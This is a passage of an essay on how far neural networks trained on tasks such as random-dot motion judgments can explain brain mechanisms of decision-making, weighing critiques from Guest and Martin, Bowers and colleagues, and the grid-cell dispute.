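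Experiments on other brain areas show that areas with different roles in a decision can affect behaviour differently when silenced. When researchers silenced the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to launch eye movements, monkeys took longer to answer, especially when the motion was weak, and their psychometric curves became steeper. A higher threshold would have these effects, according to *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, whereas silencing LIP produced a bias or no effect. *Multiple timescales of sensory-evidence accumulation across the dorsal cortex* reports that in mice judging which side had more towers, silencing different areas of cortex disrupted the use of evidence from different stretches of time. A network with several areas could predict such a pattern of effects before the experiment, and that would be far harder to get right by luck than predicting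 a drop in accuracy.

The experimenters could also check whether a choice-related signal survives when they silence nearby neurons. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* uses that comparison in four monkeys to separate signals that contribute to a choice from those that only accompany it. In the task with a neutral blue target, monkeys report when they have decided before they report their choice. This task would help show whether a push changes when the decision ends or which option the monkey chooses.

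Even then, the trained network should have to predict something that a simpler model doesn't. A drift-diffusion model that starts closer to one choice also predicts the first row of the table. The network can predict more because its activity can vary in many directions, and the lasting effect of a push depends on the selection vector, which may point away from the choice axis. The network could therefore predict that, of two equally strong pushes, one will change the monkey's choice and the other won't, even if neither initially moves activity along the choice axis. The drift-diffusion model can't make that prediction because it has only one direction. Testing the prediction would require stimulating chosen sets of neurons, which an electrode that excites everything around its tip can't do.

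## Is the step from likeness to explanation sound?

Researchers draw four different conclusions from trained networks, and a result that supports one of them may do nothing for the others.

The most ambitious claim is the mechanism claim, that a network and a brain do a task in the same way. *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) collects examples of this claim from vision research. In one, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) call networks "the leading class of candidate models of the mechanisms of visual processing" in part of the primate brain. For decisions, Mante and colleagues made the claim cautiously, proposing that the prefrontal cortex might select evidence as their network did. Yamins and Nayebi make it more generally, with a contravariance argument that implies brains and networks should converge on similar solutions to hard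 tasks.

The why claim is that networks show why brains have a feature. If training a network for a task reliably produces the feature, the demands of the task may explain why brains have it too. Kell and McDermott (2019) made this argument in *Deep neural network models of sensory systems*, and Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023) developed it in *Using artificial neural networks to ask 'why' questions of minds and brains*. Wispinski and colleagues apply it to perceptual decisions.

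The more modest hypothesis claim is that networks suggest mechanisms that researchers can then look for in animals. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026), in *The geometry of cognition*, describe recurrent networks as a place to generate and evaluate ideas about how circuits work, and Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, describe networks as a language for expressing hypotheses. The claim needs little likeness between network and brain, because a wrong suggestion wastes only the time and effort spent on the experiment that refutes it. Networks are useful in this role if they lead to experiments that researchers would not otherwise have run, as they did for Bowler and colleagues with mice. This may happen less often than the claim implies. *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024)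 notes that few studies in experimental linguistics have set out to use networks for this purpose.

The test-bed claim doesn't require networks to resemble brains. Researchers know every connection in a network, so they can check whether a method of analysis finds the right answer. Pagan and colleagues did this with their engineered networks, and Lueckmann and colleagues with their simulated fish. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, argued for such checks by applying standard neuroscience methods to a simulated computer chip. The methods found interesting patterns but didn't reveal how the chip processed information. If a method fails on a system we understand, we have reason to distrust its results for a brain. Success is less conclusive, because a brain is noisier and most of its neurons go unrecorded.

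Therefore, only the mechanism claim and the why claim depend on an argument from likeness, and critics have focused on the mechanism claim.

### Affirming the consequent

*On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest and Martin, 2023) argues that many papers reach the mechanism claim through a logical error. It summarises their reasoning as follows.

- If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, the model does what humans do.
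- This model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity.
- Therefore, this model does what humans do.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but Guest and Martin think nobody really believes the first premise. They give the example of two mantelpiece clocks that look the same and show the same time, although one has clockwork inside and the other has a microchip. Someone who took the clockwork one apart would learn nothing about how the other one works.

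If a model does what people do, it will correlate with human data. Concluding from such a correlation that the model does what people do is a mistake logicians call affirming the consequent. For example, accumulators respond faster to strong motion in the random-dot task. If a monkey does too, we can't conclude that the monkey is an accumulator, because an extrema detector also responds faster to strong motion.

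Guest and Martin add that researchers count a match with human data as evidence for the mechanism claim but treat a mismatch only as a reason to revise the network. For example, a change too small for people to see can make a network label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. If the same network's responses to ordinary photographs correlate with human data, it is a counterexample to the first premise, but researchers usually conclude that it needs different training or a better design.

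This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats a match as proof, but scientists rarely reason by strict deduction. A doctor who diagnoses measles from a child's rash is also affirming the consequent, since measles causes the rash but so do other illnesses. The diagnosis is still reasonable if the other illnesses are rare or usually look different. Guest and Martin concede that inference to the best explanation has the same logical form as the fallacy, but argue that it works only when there are good explanations to choose from, and that research on brains may not have reached that point.

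They also borrow an example from the philosopher John Norton. If we measure the melting point of one sample of a chemical element, we can generalise to all samples, because the element is the same everywhere. We can't do this with wax, because different waxes contain different substances. The two inferences have the same form but differ in what we know about the materials. For a network and a brain, we need to know how many other mechanisms would have produced the same match. That is an empirical question, and Pagan and colleagues answered it for one kind of evidence by engineering networks with quite different mechanisms, all of which gave trajectories like the monkeys'.

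### The same dispute about vision

Bowers and colleagues raise a similar objection, based on experiments with networks that recognise objects. Researchers often show the same photographs to a network and to people or monkeys, measure how well the network predicts their errors or brain activity, and rank the networks by the results. One public ranking, Brain-Score, averages results from several data sets. Bowers and colleagues contrast these experiments, which they call prediction-based, with controlled experiments, in which the researcher changes one property of the pictures to find out whether the viewer relies on it.

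A network can predict well for the wrong reason. In work that Bowers and colleagues describe, Malhotra and colleagues (2020) added pixels to photographs so that the pixels revealed the object's category. The networks learned to use the pixels and ignored the objects, even when a person could hardly see the added pixel. Dujmović and colleagues (2022) then compared a network that relied on added patches with recordings from macaques' inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. When categories that evoked similar activity in the monkeys had patches placed close together, the network's score on representational similarity analysis (RSA) was about as high as those of networks trained on natural photographs.

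The researchers had to arrange the patches to get this result, so it shows that a high score can mislead but not how often it does. A similar problem arises with natural photographs. People who see a picture with the shape of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant call it a cat, whereas many networks classify it by its texture. In ordinary photographs, a cat's shape and a cat's fur appear together, so a network that uses texture may still predict the activity of neurons that respond to shape.

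A network's score can also vary widely between sets of recordings. Bowers and colleagues found that one network scored 0.783 on one set of recordings from the primary visual cortex, which put it in the top ten, and 0.245 on another, which put it outside the top 110. Across networks, the scores on these two sets correlated at only 0.42.

Random-dot experiments are less exposed to this objection than photographs are, because the experimenter controls the coherence of the motion and can add a pulse of motion at a chosen moment. But this control doesn't help if researchers then compare only features that nearly any decision-maker would show. Bowers and colleagues argue that the best evidence for a model is that it passes "severe" tests, which it would probably fail if it were wrong, an idea they take from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models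 of cognition (ii)* (2026) likewise counts agreement with data as evidence for a claim only if the method could have shown the claim to be false.

In *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, one of the replies published with the article, Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) agreed that some claims for deep neural networks (DNNs) were exaggerated and that the networks still differ from people in important ways. But they argued that the failures are limited to current networks. Some newer ones match or beat people on many distorted images, and some rely on shape much as people do. They also pointed out that a model that accepts any image is easier to prove wrong than a theory that covers a few laboratory effects. They thought science needs both prediction and explanation, because "an explanation without prediction cannot be trusted".

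Golan and colleagues likewise emphasise that networks make testable predictions for any input, which psychological theories don't. If a network is one hypothesis written in a common language, its failure counts against that hypothesis but not against the language. This is a good defence of using networks, but it weakens the mechanism claim. If networks can express nearly any hypothesis, we learn very little from finding one that matches the brain unless we also show that others don't.

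In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, their 2023 answer to the replies, Bowers and colleagues deny that they want researchers to abandon networks. They object to requiring that a model recognise photographs before it is considered, because some older models explain important findings about human vision but can process only line drawings or other simple images.

Bowers and colleagues also discuss a study by Sexton and Love (2022) that goes beyond correlation. Sexton and Love replaced the activity in one layer of a network with brain activity recorded in response to the same picture, after a linear conversion. The network still recognised objects better than chance, but its accuracy fell from about 80% to under 10% in one experiment and from about 58% to under 2% in another. Bowers and colleagues add that a conversion could turn the brain's signals about shape into the network's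 signals about texture. Even a much smaller drop would therefore not have shown that the two systems use the same features.

### How far a match should move the odds

We can put the common core of these objections as a question about probability. Suppose that two mechanisms, A and B, could explain how a monkey decides, and that a network with mechanism A matches the monkey on some measure. Bayes' rule states how much the match should change our beliefs:

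odds of A over B after the match = odds before × P(match | A) / P(match | B)

Here P(match | A) is the probability of seeing the match if the monkey uses A, and P(match | B) is the probability if it uses B. The ratio of the two is the likelihood ratio. The table starts from even odds, with A and B each at 50%.

| P(match \| A) | P(match \| B) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of A after a match | Probability of A after a mismatch |
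|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 89% | 18% |
| 20% | 1% | 20 | 95% | 45% |

In the top row, a match is almost certain under either mechanism, so it is no evidence for one over the other. A rising psychometric curve is an example, with accumulation as A and extrema detection as B. In the middle row, a match makes the odds 8 to 1 in favour of A, a probability of about 89%. In the bottom row, A usually fails to produce the feature, but a match is stronger evidence than in the middle row because B almost never produces it. A high predictive score is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good evidence. This is why the trials in Hyafil and colleagues' study where the largest sample disagreed with the total are so useful, although they were only a few per cent of the data.

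The last column addresses the complaint that researchers count successes and excuse failures. If a match would have raised the probability of A to 89%, a mismatch must lower it to 18%. A researcher who would respond to a mismatch by adjusting the network until it matched belongs in the top row, even if the original design would have justified different numbers.

The calculation compares only the mechanisms that someone has thought of. Suppose a third mechanism, C, would also produce the match 80% of the time, and all three were equally probable beforehand. After a match, A has a probability of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1 + 0.8), or about 47%, instead of 89%. The 2013 explanation of the monkeys' prefrontal recordings became less probable in the same way when Pagan and colleagues, among others, described further mechanisms that fitted the recordings.

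Several matches also don't necessarily provide independent support for a mechanism. Three independent matches, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would multiply the odds in its favor by eight. But slower responses, more errors and more changes of mind on weak motion all follow from weak motion providing less evidence. Counting them as three independent matches would exaggerate the support for any particular mechanism.

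These probabilities are hard to know. Researchers can estimate them by building many networks with each mechanism and counting how many show the feature. But the estimates depend on how they build the networks, because ordinary training produces some solutions more often than others. Still, a rough estimate for a specific rival mechanism is more informative than a high correlation with no rival for comparison.

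Bradley Love and Robert Mok, who also replied to Bowers and colleagues, recommended a Bayesian approach of this kind. They see little point in falsifying models already known to be incomplete and would rather ask which model is most probable given the data. Bowers and colleagues answer that the result depends on which data researchers include. They expect that models unable to process photographs would often win if the data were the findings of experimental psychology. The choice of data also affects comparisons between models of decisions. Average accuracy and response times favour neither accumulation nor extrema detection, but better-designed trials favour accumulation.

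### Can the task explain the feature?

Part of this criticism doesn't apply to the why claim, because that claim doesn't require the network and the brain to share a mechanism. If networks develop a feature when trained on task T but rarely otherwise, the demands of T are a plausible reason for the feature. The argument is stronger if the networks differ internally, since the feature then can't be a quirk of one design. Kell and McDermott compare such networks to ideal observers, which are calculations of the best possible performance on a task. Nobody can calculate the ideal observer for recognising speech in a noisy street, but a network trained to do it gives a rough idea of what good performance requires.

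Some examples discussed by Bowers and colleagues show why the comparison with other tasks is essential. De Vries and colleagues found that a network trained to classify objects divided colours into categories somewhat as people do, while a network trained to classify scenes did not. This suggested that the categories come from learning to recognise objects. However, an untrained network also showed the effect to some degree, so at least part of it needed no learning. Storrs and colleagues found a clearer contrast, in which networks that learned from images without labels reproduced people's mistakes about how glossy a surface is, and networks trained with labels did not.

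A third example is that people find upside-down faces much harder to recognise than upright ones, while turning other objects upside down usually matters less. Networks trained on faces also have trouble with upside-down faces. But when Yovel and colleagues trained networks on equal numbers of pictures of people and of birds, the effect was about the same size for both. Practice with upright examples therefore explains why inverted ones are difficult, but not why the effect would be larger for faces. Most studies of human experts in other categories still find a larger effect for faces. Yovel and colleagues suggest this is because even birdwatchers have had more practice with faces than with birds, which experimenters could test.

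Wispinski and colleagues made such comparisons for decisions by training some agents without noise and others without memory. Three worries about their explanation remain.

Accumulation is close to the best strategy for the random-dot task, so many kinds of learner would find it. If an accumulator is right about 74% of the time with ten samples, an extrema detector, which decides when a single sample crosses a threshold and guesses if none does, is right at most about 65% of the time with the same samples, whichever threshold it uses. Any learner that can remember and gains from being right therefore has a reason to accumulate, and it makes little difference whether it learns by backpropagation, a genetic algorithm or evolution.

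This helps the why claim, because the explanation doesn't depend on how networks learn. But the network also contributes less, because mathematicians had worked out the advantage of accumulating evidence decades before anyone trained a network on moving dots. A network adds more when the task is too complicated for such a calculation, as when an agent has to learn both to see the dots and to move an arm.

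If almost any near-optimal learner accumulates evidence, the fact that both the monkey and the network do so reveals little about whether their circuits work alike. Habits that reduce the learner's reward are more informative. For instance, the mice in the experiments of Liebana and colleagues developed one-sided strategies, which also appeared in a two-layer network but not in a one-layer network.

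### Who set the task?

Another worry is that the experimenter chose the task. Britten and colleagues designed the random-dot display to make subjects pool many signals, so it's hardly surprising that agents trained on it learn to pool them.

Monkeys also don't start as random networks. They learn the task in a few months with a brain that evolved for other purposes, so the task can't explain why LIP neurons can accumulate evidence. At most it explains why a trained monkey uses that ability when it looks at dots. Bowers and colleagues similarly doubt that evolution optimised the human visual system for naming objects, which is what most vision networks are trained to do. Evolution modifies what already exists, under pressures that change over time, and can produce designs that no single optimisation would. They cite the human spine, which is prone to injury because it is a modified version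 of a horizontal one.

Defenders of the why claim can reply that the dots stand for a large family of natural decisions, such as judging in poor light whether an animal is approaching. That is plausible, but it changes the claim to one about noisy evidence in natural life favouring accumulation, which researchers should test by training agents on many natural tasks. If agents developed accumulation whenever their evidence was noisy and spread over time, and rarely otherwise, the choice of one laboratory task would matter much less. However, the food-gathering agents in Wispinski's thesis seemed to accumulate without any added noise, so accumulation may not depend so closely on noisy evidence.

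### The dispute about grid cells

The remaining worry is that researchers may have found the likeness by adjusting settings. The best-known case concerns grid cells, which are neurons in the entorhinal cortex. Each one fires at many places in a room, and the places form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. From 2018, several groups trained networks to do path integration, which is keeping track of position from one's own movements, and found units with similar patterns. They took this as support for the idea that grid cells exist because animals need to do path integration.

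Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) challenged this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. They trained thousands of networks with different settings. Almost all learned path integration, but only a small share developed grid-like units. Whether they did depended heavily on the form of the target output. A network could learn to report its position as a pair of coordinates, or to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, which fire when the animal is at one particular spot. Grid-like units appeared mainly when the simulated cells were also suppressed in a ring around that spot, and when the spot and ring were within a suitable range of sizes. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete concluded that these choices, made by researchers who knew what they were looking for, explained the patterns better than path integration did.

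Some of the researchers behind the original models replied in *When and why grid cells appear or do not appear in trained path integrators* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2022). Their 2019 mathematical theory predicts which forms of output lead to grid-like units. They argue that the result isn't fragile, because the units appear when the theory predicts them and not otherwise. Schaeffer, Khona and other colleagues answered in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023) that the theory's predictions are only sometimes correct.

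Both sides accept that the form of the network's output matters, which undermines the simplest version of the claim that grid cells exist because animals need path integration. If most networks that do path integration have no grid-like units, that need can't be the whole explanation. A theory that specifies the extra conditions is an improvement, because neuroscientists can then check whether animals' place cells meet them. Until the conditions have independent support, they remain assumptions of the explanation.

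Accumulation in random-dot agents is probably less fragile than grid-like units in trained networks, since accumulating earns more reward and grid-like units seem to offer little advantage. But Wispinski and colleagues found their agents' settings through an informal search and varied only a few of them afterwards. A sweep across architectures, frame counts, noise levels and reward schemes would show how often agents that do the task well also accumulate evidence.

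### From a model's mechanism to a hypothesis

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, offer a way to use networks without settling these arguments first. They write mainly about mechanistic interpretability, the study of how artificial networks work internally, and draw on the history of neuroscience. In their view, a mechanism found in a model is at first only a source of hypotheses about the outside world, because the model may have learned to produce the right answers in a different way from the system researchers want to understand.

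Even establishing the mechanism inside the model takes several steps, and Hu and colleagues warn against skipping any of them. One step is to distinguish the information present in the system from the information it uses. An experimenter who only decoded the 2013 network's activity would have found the irrelevant evidence but not learned that it had no lasting effect on the choice.

An explanation must also separate whether a part matters from what it does. In zebra finches, briefly silencing a region involved in song disrupts singing at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also upsets circuits downstream, so its effect exaggerates the region's own contribution. The disputes about silencing LIP raise a similar problem, since the effects of an intervention reflect how the rest of the brain reacts as well as what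 the silenced area does.

Researchers must also work out how the parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment by Li and colleagues (2016) on mice that had to remember a planned movement during a delay. Neurons on both sides of the frontal cortex signalled the coming movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. Silencing one side alone would not have revealed that each side could hold the plan and restore the other.

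Hu and colleagues recommend that once researchers have a precise mechanism, they test its predictions independently of the analysis that produced it and, where possible, independently of the model. Researchers could use new behavioural experiments, new recordings or interventions. The recordings that led Mante and colleagues to propose their mechanism, for example, can't also serve as an independent test of it.

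The advice applies even more strongly to task-trained networks. Hu and colleagues mostly have in mind models that learned from data about the system under study. A network trained to judge dots was not trained on data from monkeys, so its mechanism is weaker evidence about the monkey's. A mistaken hypothesis can still be useful, though. The selection vector may not explain how monkeys ignore irrelevant evidence, but researchers later used its mathematics to describe the alternatives.

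### Does the brain make decisions at all?

All these claims assume that the brain has a decision process for a network to resemble. The neuroscientist Thomas James questions this assumption in *Sensorimotor Mechanisms of Decisions and Actions*, which he posted as a preprint in July 2025 and published in the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience* in 2026.

James objects to the standard picture in which the brain senses, then decides, then acts. He defines a decision as a private mental event and a choice as an observable action. On his view, activity in the nervous system causes both, and the decision does not cause the action. He compares a decision to an object's centre of gravity, which only describes how the object's parts are arranged. Moving a part changes the centre of gravity, but nobody can change the object by acting on the centre of gravity itself. Likewise, he argues, "the decision"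 describes what the neurons do and is not a further step between sensing and moving.

He objects to neuroscientists taking the mental category of decisions and looking for a part of the brain that matches it, but he doesn't deny that people make decisions. Nield (2026), in *A Neuroscientist Says Your Brain May Not Actually Make Decisions*, reports another of his examples, a robot programmed to turn towards targets and avoid collisions. The robot may end up following the walls of a room, which looks like a strategy although nothing in the robot chose it. Nield notes that the paper contains no experiments.

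The argument has limited force against the work on random dots, because neuroscientists there usually use "decision" to mean a physical process in which neural activity builds up until the animal commits to a movement. This process can cause an eye movement without any private mental event in between. The trained agents don't have a separate decider either. Their recurrent units turn pixels into actions, and "accumulating evidence" describes what the units do. Experiments can show whether that description is accurate.

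James's more useful criticism is that an experiment can't show whether sensing and acting influence each other if the animal can respond only after a stimulus and its responses don't change what it sees. In the random-dot task, the monkey can't improve its view of the motion. An agent trained on the same task learns under the same restriction, so if both first gather evidence and then act, the likeness may come from the design of the task. Wispinski and colleagues' arm-reaching agents could change course while the dots were still moving, but their movements didn't affect the dots. A better test would let the animal and the agent move to get better evidence, as a person steps closer to read a sign.

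Recordings already provide wide support for a less radical view, that the brain makes decisions but no single area makes them alone. Chandrasekaran, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *No Central Executive*, describe a shift away from the idea that evidence passes through a series of areas, each with its own function. More recent findings suggest that decisions emerge from many areas that continually influence one another. If so, it would be a mistake to match one layer of a network to LIP and treat that layer as the decision mechanism, even if the two had identical activity.
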